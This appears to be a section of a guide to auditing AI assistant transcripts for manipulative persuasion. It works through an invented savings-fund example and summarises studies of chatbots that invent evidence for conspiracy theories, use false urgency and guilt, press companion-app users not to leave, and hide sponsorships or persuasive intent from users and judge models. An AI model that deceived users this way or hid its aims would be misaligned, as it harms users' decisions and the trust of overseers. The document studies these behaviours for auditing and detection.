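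### Arguing for false conclusions

Many of the political positions in that study have respectable arguments on both sides. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion about conspiracy theories instead. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. In the first three experiments, an automated check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

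Those three experiments all used GPT-4o, but with different safeguards and instructions. Here a false claim is one that supported the model's assigned side and scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy:

| Model and instructions | Change in belief, arguing for | False claims, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
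| Standard model, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard model, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

When the models were free to lie, they promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them. Instructing them to be accurate made them roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but hardly changed how well they debunked them.

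Some of that drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory at all. In these conversations, the model often started laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. When the model argued for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's.

This seems to be stronger evidence than the 2025 study that false claims matter. The results probably differ because a model arguing about taxes or housing has plenty of true facts to use on either side. A model arguing that the moon landing was faked has few, so it becomes much less persuasive when it can't make things up.

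Even so, the share of false claims is a poor guide to how persuasive a model was. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues used four newer models, all free to invent evidence:

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 was supposed to promote the conspiracy theory but argued against it in most of those conversations, so belief in the theory fell. Of the three models that generally complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and had the largest effect.

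Accurate conversations could mislead people too. In the first two experiments, the quarter of promoting conversations whose claims were most accurate still raised belief by about 11 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to true statements chosen or arranged to mislead, which checking claims one by one cannot detect.

In one extreme case, a participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied a series of fabricated facts. By Bayes' rule, that shift would require a likelihood ratio of about 103. Small differences near the top of the scale change this figure a lot. A final rating of 97% would have required a ratio of only 34, but false claims can't justify either shift.

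All the participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI might have misled them, and had a second conversation in which a model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this cut belief by 19 points, to below its starting level. The belief of the person in the example fell to 10%. The warning itself may have caused some of the drop, but the result suggests that an audit's list of false claims could also be used to correct what users have been told.

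These experiments also show why an auditor shouldn't give much credit for novelty. Participants rated on a ten-point scale how much they had learned that they "had not heard before". In the first experiment, the model that promoted conspiracy theories averaged 6.2 and the one that debunked them averaged 5.1. Invented facts are nearly always new to the listener, so a check that rewarded novelty without testing truth would favour speakers who make things up.

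The user may already know a claim that is new to the conversation. If the savings user had read about the 9% return in the fund's brochure the day before, their 40% confidence would already have been based partly on it. Hearing it again should then have moved them little or not at all, and nearly all of the 30-point shift would be unexplained.

### How much of the check can be automated

Software can now do most of the checking of claims about public facts. In Costello and colleagues' procedure, one language model extracted the claims, sorted them into six categories and kept only those concrete enough to check. It also labelled each claim as supporting or opposing the conspiracy theory. A second model searched the web and scored the claims for accuracy. In the first three experiments, the persuading models made about 35 claims per conversation, of which 12 or 13 were checkable and relevant.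 A step that marks claims already made in the conversation would be simple to add.

The results depend on choices that an auditor should report. Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false if it scored below 40, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) counted it as accurate only if it scored above 50. A claim that scored 45 would be inaccurate in the second study but not false in the first. Procedures also differ in what counts as a separate claim, so it isn't safe to compare totals from different audits.

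Opinions are the most obvious gap. "This is a sensible choice for someone in your position" may be the most influential sentence in a conversation, but the extraction step is designed to leave it out because it contains no fact to look up. A speaker who relies entirely on opinions will have no claims to check. The 2025 study left such conversations out of its accuracy figures, which is reasonable for research. An audit should list them under a separate heading, because a conversation in which the software found nothing to check may look the same as one that passed.

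An auditor can't check whether a forecast is true when it is made. If the assistant had told the user that the fund would return 9% next year, the auditor could only ask what the forecast was based on and whether the assistant sounded more certain than that basis warranted. The fund's actual return wouldn't show whether the forecast was justified, since a reckless forecast can turn out to be right.

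Facts also change, so an auditor checking last year's logs needs the figures as they stood on the day of each conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their fact-checks in April and May 2025, on conversations that went back to the previous December. Few political facts will have changed in that time, but returns, prices and special offers might have.

The biggest problem in checking the savings conversation is that some claims depend on private facts. A web search could probably confirm the 9% return, but it might find nothing on the age of the fund's customers or the terms of the offer. A checker that has to score every claim might then mark a true deadline as false or a false one as plausible, so it needs a separate label for claims it can't verify. Someone then has to get the terms from the operator, the company that told the assistant to promote the fund.

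## Checking for tactics that exploit biases

The Friday deadline is false, and it also pressures the savings user. People tend to hurry when they think they are about to lose a chance, even one that isn't worth having. Under the exploiting-biases criterion, a speaker who relies on such a predictable mistake is persuading illegitimately.

El-Sayed and colleagues describe biases as predictable errors that come from relying on mental shortcuts, or heuristics. For example, people may judge a medical treatment differently if they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate, though the two rates give the same information. The argument for the criterion is that a speaker who knows about such an error can steer people without giving them any better reason to agree.

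A transcript shows the tactics that tend to trigger biases, but not whether a bias changed the user's mind. In practice, applying the criterion therefore means checking the transcript against a list of tactics.

### From biases to a list of tactics

El-Sayed and colleagues group the persuasive features of AI systems under six mechanisms: building trust, seeming human, personalising messages, deceiving, using manipulative strategies, and changing how a choice is presented. The manipulative strategies include threats, unfounded promises and gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality). One way to change how a choice is presented is anchoring, where the first figure someone hears influences their later judgements.

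Muir and colleagues built their taxonomy of seven strategies, divided into 42 techniques, from 34 articles on influence in settings that ranged from negotiations to online grooming. Two team members labeled the strategies in 12 transcripts and agreed closely, with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, they knew the taxonomy well, and they labeled the kind of influence in each message without judging whether it was unfair.

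Participants in the same study then rated 40 of the techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. The two taxonomies treat urgency, social pressure and guilt differently:

| Tactic | Place in El-Sayed and colleagues | Place in Muir and colleagues | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | No entry | Reminding someone of scarcity (negotiating) | 3.29 |
| Social pressure | Social conformity pressure (manipulative strategies) | Referring to group opinions (social proof) | 3.44 |
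| | | Referring to social norms (social proof) | 3.50 |
| | | Applying peer pressure (social proof) | 4.87 |
| Appeal to guilt | Stimulating negative emotions (manipulative strategies) | Eliciting feelings of guilt (appeals to emotion) | 4.49 |

Neither taxonomy has an entry for *false* urgency. "Reminding someone of scarcity" covers both real and invented shortages, which may be why its mean rating fell a little short of manipulation. To catch false deadlines, an auditor therefore needs a separate codebook entry, like the one given earlier.

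Social pressure probably needs more than one label. El-Sayed and colleagues include under it both warnings that other people will disapprove and plain statements about what most people do. Muir and colleagues' participants saw a large difference between peer pressure and a mention of social norms. "Most people your age have already moved their savings into it" is much closer to a mention of social norms.

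Both taxonomies cover acceptable tactics as well as harmful ones. They include politeness, humour and presenting evidence, so an auditor who flagged every entry would flag nearly every helpful conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues rate the inherent harm of personalisation as low and that of manipulative strategies as high, so auditors could sensibly start with manipulative strategies.

A long list can also be hard for readers to use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that labels messages with 17 tactics, grouped into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, participants found the three groups easier to understand than all the detail at once. An audit could likewise report rates for a few groups and put the individual tactics in an appendix.

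### Labelling three tactics

Labelling a tactic takes four steps:

1. Mark the exact words that put pressure on the user.
2. Name the tactic, using the codebook.
3. Write down what would have to be true for the pressure to be fair.
4. Check those conditions and change the label if necessary.

**False urgency.** As in the earlier codebook entry, "The offer closes on Friday" is coded "urgency, unverified" at first. The code changes to "false urgency" if the auditor checks the terms and finds that the deadline isn't real.

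**Social pressure.** The assistant says, "Most people your age have already moved their savings into it." The initial label is "social norm, unverified" rather than "peer pressure", because the assistant doesn't suggest that anyone will disapprove of the user, as it would by saying "Your friends will think you're foolish". The appeal is legitimate only if the statement is true and other people's choices are a reasonable guide for this user. People of the same age may be saving for similar purposes, so their choices could be informative if they had compared several funds first. But nothing supports the statement, so the label becomes "social norm, unsupported".

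**Appeal to guilt.** The assistant in the savings conversation didn't appeal to guilt, but suppose it had added, "Your children will pay for it if you leave this money in the bank." This would connect the user's choice with harm to someone else. For the appeal to be fair, the harm must be likely, the user must have some responsibility for preventing it, and the guilt must be proportionate to the stakes. An auditor can investigate the first condition by comparing the bank's interest rate with inflation. The other two are moral judgements that an auditor can't settle from any record.

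If the user had said earlier that the money was for their daughter's university fees next year, reminding them of her could be a fair way to warn them against a risky fund. We should therefore expect raters to disagree more about appeals to guilt than about deadlines or claims about other people.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose two raters each read the same 100 conversations and look for false urgency. Each flags 10, and six of those are the same conversations:

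| | Second rater flags | Second rater doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First rater doesn't flag | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 conversations, but in most of those neither flagged anything, and two people flagging at random would agree on many of those too. If each flags 10% at random, both will flag a given conversation 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and neither will flag it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%.

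Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". In this example, the raters flagged 14 conversations between them and agreed on fewer than half.

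Kappa also depends on how common the tactic is. If each rater had flagged 50 conversations and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1 for rare tactics because it estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, the AC1 estimate of chance agreement is 18%, which gives a score of 0.90. The same labels can therefore look mediocre or excellent depending on the measure, so an audit should publish the full table as well as the score.

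Two statistics related to kappa are common in this literature. Fleiss' kappa is for more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing ratings. For both, as for kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### How well people and judge models agree

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses dialogues from film scripts, labelled by people. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants often have reason to manipulate each other. For *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote both sides of conversations between a chatbot and a user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 AI models in conversations with a user played by GPT-4o, and compares a judge model's scores with people's. None of these datasets contains real users talking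 to an AI system.

| Study | Conversations | Who rated them | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4,000 from film scripts | Three people each | Fleiss' kappa 0.596 |
| Khanna and colleagues | 220 from a reality show | Five people each | Fleiss' kappa 0.429 |
| Contro and colleagues | 553 with simulated users | Three people each for a subset of 100 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.61, AC1 0.80 |
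| Yue and colleagues | 13,000 with simulated users | A judge model for all, two people each for 1,680 | Correlation 0.459 between judge and people |

The first three rows show how well people agreed on whether a conversation contained any manipulation at all. Naming the tactic was harder. Contro and colleagues give separate figures for seven tactics, which they took from the philosopher Robert Noggle, whose own account of manipulation turns on faulty mental states:

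| Tactic | Krippendorff's alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Exaggerating a fear | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Pressure to return a favour | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Undermining the user's confidence ("negging") | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Raters agreed fairly well about peer pressure and poorly about guilt, as we would expect if labelling guilt requires more moral judgement. They had passed a screening test on the definitions, so a lack of training probably doesn't fully explain the poor agreement. The list doesn't include false urgency, so an auditor can't use these figures to judge how reliable that label would be.

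Some of the labels were also very broad. Raters found gaslighting in 92% of the conversations in which the researchers had told a model to use it, but also in 56% of those in which the model was told only to be persuasive. Overall, they saw manipulation in about 84% of the conversations with instructions to manipulate, 75% of those with instructions to persuade and 10% of those with instructions to help. Contro and colleagues conclude that models often resort to manipulation when told to persuade. They may well be right, but raters who tended to treat any forceful persuasion as manipulative would have produced similar figures.

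#### Judge models

MentalManip is mainly of historical interest because the judge models it tested are long out of date. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of the 899 dialogues that all three human raters had judged free of manipulation, often because it misclassified swearing or general hostility as manipulation.

The study also shows how the choice of sample can inflate a judge model's measured precision (the share of its flags that are right). About 69% of the dialogues that all three raters agreed on were manipulative, because the researchers had selected likely candidates in advance. GPT-4 Turbo's precision on this set was 79%, but flagging every dialogue would have given 69%. When Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 dialogues that the model had flagged in the unfiltered film scripts, they judged only 464 to be manipulative, a precision of 34%.

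Later models also struggled. In Khanna and colleagues' study, GPT-4o named the manipulation techniques correctly in at most 42% of the reality-show dialogues. Contro and colleagues found that a small model trained on their own data performed about as well as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they considered neither reliable enough for real-world oversight. Today's models are much more capable and may do better, but that needs testing on the logs an auditor actually has.

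Yue and colleagues report a correlation of 0.459, which means the two sets of scores share only about 21% of their variation. They present this as strong evidence that their judge model is reliable, but it seems weaker than that to me as a basis for flagging conversations.

The researchers also put every rater's scores on a common scale before calculating the correlation. Some people's original totals ran from 0 to 120, while most of the judge's fell between 20 and 40. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether the judge and the human raters would have flagged the same conversations.

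Unlike most auditors, the judge could also read the private reasoning that each model wrote before replying. Its instructions were to count even one unnecessary expression of empathy if the reasoning showed that the model had planned it. An auditor with only the transcript couldn't tell such an expression from ordinary kindness.

### Replies to a goodbye

Raters can agree much more closely when they know exactly which part of a transcript to check. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, reply when a user says goodbye. Agreement between the two raters ranged from 0.91 to 1 across six apps.

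The share of manipulative replies varied a lot:

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, which would bring it down to about 31%. The most common tactic, found in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pressing the user to respond (20%) and playing on a fear of missing out (16%). The researchers analysed only the replies on which both raters agreed, so the figures exclude the most doubtful cases, though there can't have been many.

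A goodbye makes labelling easier because the rater has only one reply to read and the user has just said what they want. Recognising most of the tactics also requires no outside facts. For example, an auditor can see from the transcript alone that a chatbot has ignored a goodbye.

Auditors of other systems could look for similar moments, such as when a user declines an offer or asks to cancel a subscription. In the fund company's logs, they could search for phrases like "I'd like to think about it" and label only the assistant's next message. This would miss any earlier pressure. The savings user never hesitated, so the search would not find the Friday deadline.

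### When the same words are fair

The main objection to labelling tactics is that the same words can be fair or unfair. A deadline may be real, and fear may be warranted. For example, an assistant is right to create urgency and fear when it tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance immediately.

Yue and colleagues' codebook, for example, defines false urgency as creating "groundless panic", but to apply the label, the judge has to look for expressions such as "must act immediately". The advice about the ambulance would match this rule without meeting the definition.

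If a language model invents both a product and a deadline for buying it in a simulated conversation, there may be no terms of sale to check. Raters can agree that the message sounds pushy, but there is no fact about whether the deadline is real. Agreement figures for simulated conversations therefore mostly measure how consistently raters recognise certain kinds of wording. They don't measure how often raters would be right about a real offer.

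Researchers can avoid this by writing the facts into the scenario. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that tried to influence each other. They used model graders to label the techniques and to check for claims that contradicted the scenario's documents. Someone auditing real logs has to assemble the equivalent documents, such as the terms of the offer and the fund's customer figures.

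It makes sense to report a message's wording separately from whether its claims are true. Suppose an auditor finds 100 messages that mention a deadline, and the deadline is real in 60, false in 25 and unverifiable in 15. Reporting "100 cases of urgency" would make the system look four times as bad as the 25 confirmed cases justify. It would also count against an honest tax assistant, which has good reason to mention deadlines every year.

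### Whether mental shortcuts are errors

A deeper objection is that the tendencies these tactics exploit may not be errors. Much of the talk about exploiting biases draws on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed that people predictably depart from the standard model of rational choice. But another psychologist, Gerd Gigerenzer, defends mental shortcuts. According to El-Sayed and colleagues' summary of his view, simple rules based on experience can often lead to better decisions under uncertainty than complex analysis alone.

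Someone who can't evaluate investment funds might do quite well by copying what many people in a similar position have chosen, provided that some of those people knew what they were doing. If so, a speaker who truthfully reports what most people do is giving the user useful information, and an auditor who flags that report as exploiting a bias is penalising good advice.

An auditor can avoid deciding which mental shortcuts are biases by restricting the list to tactics that rest on a falsehood. A false deadline, for example, is unfair even if hurrying to meet deadlines is generally sensible, because it misleads people about how much time they have.

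The restriction excludes unfair pressure that involves no false statement. An assistant could repeat a true deadline in every message, flatter the user, or describe a treatment only by its death rate to frighten them. An auditor could record such cases under a separate heading and ask a person to review them, without counting them as confirmed violations.

Checking for these tactics can overlap with fact-checking, but labeling the tactic is still useful. The false Friday deadline is hardly evidence that the fund is a good choice, so an auditor who only weighed evidence might dismiss it as a minor error. The label draws attention to how the deadline could stop the user from taking time to compare funds or ask about fees.

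The deadline clearly belongs on the restricted list, because the terms of the offer contradict it. The claim about people of the user's age is harder to classify, since a lack of support doesn't prove it false, but simple arithmetic might settle it. If the country has eight million people of about the user's age, the claim is true only if more than four million of them have moved their savings into this one fund. An auditor who learned that the fund had 200,000 customers in total could call the claim false without knowing any of their ages.

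If the operator won't release that figure, the label should stay "social norm, unsupported". The auditor can still criticise the assistant for stating something as fact without evidence, but should count the case separately from the false deadline.

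## Checking for one-sided selection and a concealed aim

Suppose the assistant had never mentioned the Friday deadline or the other savers, and had told the user only that the fund has returned 9% a year for five years. Everything it said would be true, and it would have used none of the tactics on the auditor's list. But the user still wouldn't know about the yearly fee, or that the operator had told the assistant to promote the fund.

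### How true statements mislead

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by having grounds for what they say, giving as much information as needed, and being relevant and clear. Listeners therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Someone who asks about moving their savings and hears about returns but not charges may reasonably assume there are no charges worth mentioning.

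Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used Grice's principles to study chatbots whose operators have sponsors. In one experiment, a user asked to book a flight with a particular airline, and the model had information about a more expensive flight with a sponsor. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in any of the replies, so an auditor who only checked facts would have passed them all. But when models brought up the sponsored flight, they concealed the price in 21% of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65%.

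A single transcript rarely reveals one-sided selection, because every reply leaves out nearly everything someone could say on the subject. An omission misleads only if the missing fact matters to the decision and the user doesn't already know it. When an assistant recommends a fund without mentioning its fee, a reader has to know about the fee to notice the omission, because the transcript would look the same if the fund were free.

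Even an auditor who knows about the fund's fee can't tell from one conversation why the assistant left it out. The assistant may leave out every fund's fees to keep its answers short, which would be poor advice but not favouritism.

### Hidden or careless influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. People can allow for an influence they know about. For example, a saver who knows that the assistant is there to sell the fund can give less weight to its praise.

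Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that manipulation is sometimes open. In one example, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what her father is doing, but it still seems manipulative.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a buyer sees through a salesperson's trick, the trick no longer counts as manipulation, although the salesperson has done nothing differently. He worries that this encourages regulators to train potential victims instead of restraining manipulators.

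An auditor can avoid this second problem by judging whether the speaker tried to hide the influence. Susser and colleagues call this attempt central to manipulation, although they say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of the influence. This test doesn't help with the father's guilt trip, which he didn't try to hide.

Klenk argues instead that a manipulator always wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows them good reasons for it. He first called this "careless". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he later replaced the word with "indifferent" because people took "careless" to mean lazy. A manipulator can plan every word and still be indifferent to whether the other person sees good reasons.

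The two views would have an auditor look for different things:

| | Hidden influence | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | An aim or method that the assistant didn't disclose and the user couldn't easily discover | A choice of content that makes sense as promotion but not as help with the decision |
| Evidence in the savings case | The instruction to promote the fund, and no mention of it in the conversation | The missing fee, especially if the assistant mentions the fees of other funds |
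| If the assistant had said that it was promoting the fund | Its aim would no longer be hidden, though the fee still would be | The missing fee would count just as much |

Under the indifference view, a lot of ordinary selling counts as manipulation. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. An auditor looking for *illegitimate* persuasion would therefore need a further rule, such as a duty to mention all charges.

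Indifference is also hard to detect from a speaker's words, since the same words can be fair or unfair. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests comparing what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. That second text is hypothetical, but the system's descriptions of products it has no reason to favour may be a workable substitute.

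### Reading the instructions beside the transcript

The more direct check is to look for the aim in the system's instructions, which are linked records. It has four steps:

1. Get the version of the instructions that was in force on the day of the conversation.
2. Mark any passage that asks the assistant to favour a product or to keep something from the user.
3. Search the assistant's messages for a disclosure of that aim, and note whether it came before the user decided.
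4. Use the product's own documents to list the facts that a careful buyer would want, and mark the ones the assistant left out.

In the savings conversation, the auditor finds an instruction to promote the fund, no disclosure and an omitted fee. The auditor should also note whether the conversation took place on the fund company's own website, where users may expect a sales pitch.

A concealed aim and one-sided selection are best recorded as separate findings, because a system can conceal a sponsor without slanting its descriptions. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus concealed the sponsorship in at least 95% of the replies that brought up the sponsored flight, but described that flight more favourably in at most 4%. Grok 4.1 Fast concealed the sponsorship in only 35% to 38% of such replies, but described the flight more favourably in at least 93%. Newer models have replaced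 both, so these figures don't describe current products.

Instructions also don't determine how a system behaves. Wu and colleagues gave 23 models the same mild suggestion to favour sponsors, and asked them to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost about half as much. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast 83%. For some OpenAI models, the rate was often above 90% even when the researchers had told them to act only in the customer's interest. An auditor therefore can't clear a system just because its instructions look harmless.

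An automated check can miss concealment when the judge model sees text that the user didn't. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiments and at first found that models concealed the sponsorship only 3% of the time, compared with the original figure of about 96%. Their judge model had read the private reasoning that the models wrote before replying, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the instructions, and it counted that as telling the user. An auditor who gives a judge model the instructions and the transcript together risks the same mistake. It is safer to have the judge look for disclosures in the user-facing messages alone and to bring in the instructions afterwards.

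### Comparing descriptions across many conversations

An auditor who can't get the instructions, or who wants to know whether they made any difference, can test whether the system describes favoured and unfavoured options differently when the facts are alike.

Suppose the assistant also answers questions about a rival fund with the same fee and the same level of risk. The auditor picks 100 descriptions of each fund at random, each from a different conversation, and replaces the funds' names with letters so that raters don't know which one the operator favours. The raters then mark whether each description mentions a drawback:

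| | Mentions a drawback | Mentions none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured fund | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Rival fund | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The difference is 40 percentage points. To see how much of it could be chance, the auditor calculates the standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from sample to sample:

standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.065

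The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.065 = 0.27 to 0.53

If the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference. This interval runs from 27 to 53 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With the same percentages but only 10 descriptions of each fund, the interval would run from about 0 to 80 points, which is too wide to show much.

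The interval allows for chance but not for other differences between the conversations. People who ask about the rival may be more cautious and ask about fees more often, which would prompt the assistant to mention them. One remedy is to use only descriptions the assistant gave before the user mentioned fees. Another is to compare descriptions of the same fund before and after the operator started promoting it.

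Labelling errors can also distort the gap. If raters miss a fifth of the drawbacks for both funds, the counts fall to 24 and 56 and the gap shrinks to 32 points. If they miss more drawbacks for the favoured fund than for the other, perhaps because the assistant words them more gently, the gap will look too large.

Researchers can rule out many of these explanations by choosing the favoured option at random. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsored airlines this way, so a fair adviser should have described the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time. Since the sponsored flights also cost much more, a system that did so less than half the time could still be biased.

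Auditors without access to logs have to ask the questions themselves, each one several times. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, evaluated 1,536 responses to real shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. They also warn that answers from a developer interface may not match what consumers see in the chatbot.

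A checker can also compare each message with a plain list of facts. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) showed simulated travellers the same holiday package twice, once with a message from a model that knew about the commission and once with a bare factual description. With one of the two models that played the travellers, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points. But Liu used only travellers close to the borderline, so the effect in ordinary conversations would probably be smaller.

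### An experiment with sponsored books

The best evidence on how well such comparisons work comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the books shown to each person as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

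Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had promoted:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
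| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly.

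The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that really were sponsored, averaged over all participants, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. It can therefore be lower than the share of participants who noticed bias. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut the score from 17.9% to 9.5%, and the share who noticed any bias from 22.3% to 14.6%. Some of those who noticed bias may simply have been suspicious, since 11.7% of search users also reported bias and the books they named were sponsored only about a quarter of the time.

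#### Labels and satisfaction

An auditor who checks only for disclosure would pass the labelled chatbot, because its aim was disclosed. Yet it described the books in nearly the same slanted way as the unlabelled chatbot, and most people still chose a sponsored one. The share who did so was 5.7 points lower than with the unlabelled chatbot, a difference that was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a drop of up to 15 points. This supports Klenk's claim that influence can be open and still give people a poor view of their reasons.

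User satisfaction doesn't show that the advice was fair either. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of participants in each condition kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. But people may be happy with a book because nobody described the others well to them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions.

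#### How the descriptions differed

The researchers also labelled every book description in the persuasion conditions for 11 strategies, six that promote a book and five that run it down. They then compared sponsored with unsponsored books. A positive figure here means that the feature was more common, or the description longer, for sponsored books:

| Feature of the description | Told to persuade | Told to persuade and hide its intent |
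|---|---|---|
| Links the book to the user's own tastes | +65 points | +33 points |
| Adds caveats or warnings | −55 points | −38 points |
| Is flat and minimal | −42 points | −8 points |
| Length | +67 words | +29 words |

Outright false claims in favour of a book were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, so most of the slant came from emphasis and tone. A separate analysis of wording found almost no differences when the chatbot was not told to persuade, which is encouraging because a useful check should not find bias in neutral descriptions.

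When the chatbot was hiding its intent, 85% of participants noticed no bias, but the comparison still showed a 38-point gap in caveats. The 8-point gap in flat descriptions would be easy to miss in a small audit, because with 100 descriptions of each kind, the confidence interval can extend up to 14 points on either side.

Criticising the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored books. Caveats about unsponsored books had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored one. When the chatbot added caveats to every unsponsored book and to no sponsored one, the user was about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than when it treated both equally. The models chose their own strategies during each conversation, so the association may not be causal. An auditor should still sample descriptions of the rival fund as carefully as those of the favoured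 one.

Three language models did the labelling, and a strategy counted only if all three agreed. On a test sample of only 75 descriptions, their labels matched those of two human raters with an average kappa of 0.88. The two humans agreed least about flat descriptions (0.67), understandably, since raters have to judge how much effort went into them. The study covered one cheap product and a single shopping session, so the results might be different for advice about savings.

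### What a pattern shows about one user

In the book experiment, the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they can say that sponsorship caused the differences in how the chatbot described the books. An auditor with ordinary logs can say that the assistant mentions drawbacks less often for the favoured fund, but needs more evidence to say why. The gap could come from the operator's instructions, the model's training, or a real difference between the funds that the auditor overlooked.

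The pattern is weaker evidence about any single user. In the invented counts, 30 of the 100 people who heard about the favoured fund also heard about a drawback, and 70 didn't. Some of those 70 might not have heard about one from an even-handed assistant either. If the assistant had treated the favoured fund like its rival, 70 people would have heard about a drawback instead of 30. Favouritism therefore accounts for at least 40 of the 70 omissions, but the counts don't show which ones.

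The savings user's case is clearer, because the fund's list of charges and the operator's instructions show directly that the assistant left out the fee and concealed its aim. The pattern makes it more likely that the assistant left out the fee because of that aim. It can't show whether the user already knew about the fee, or would have kept the money in the bank after hearing about it.

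## Checking whether reason was bypassed

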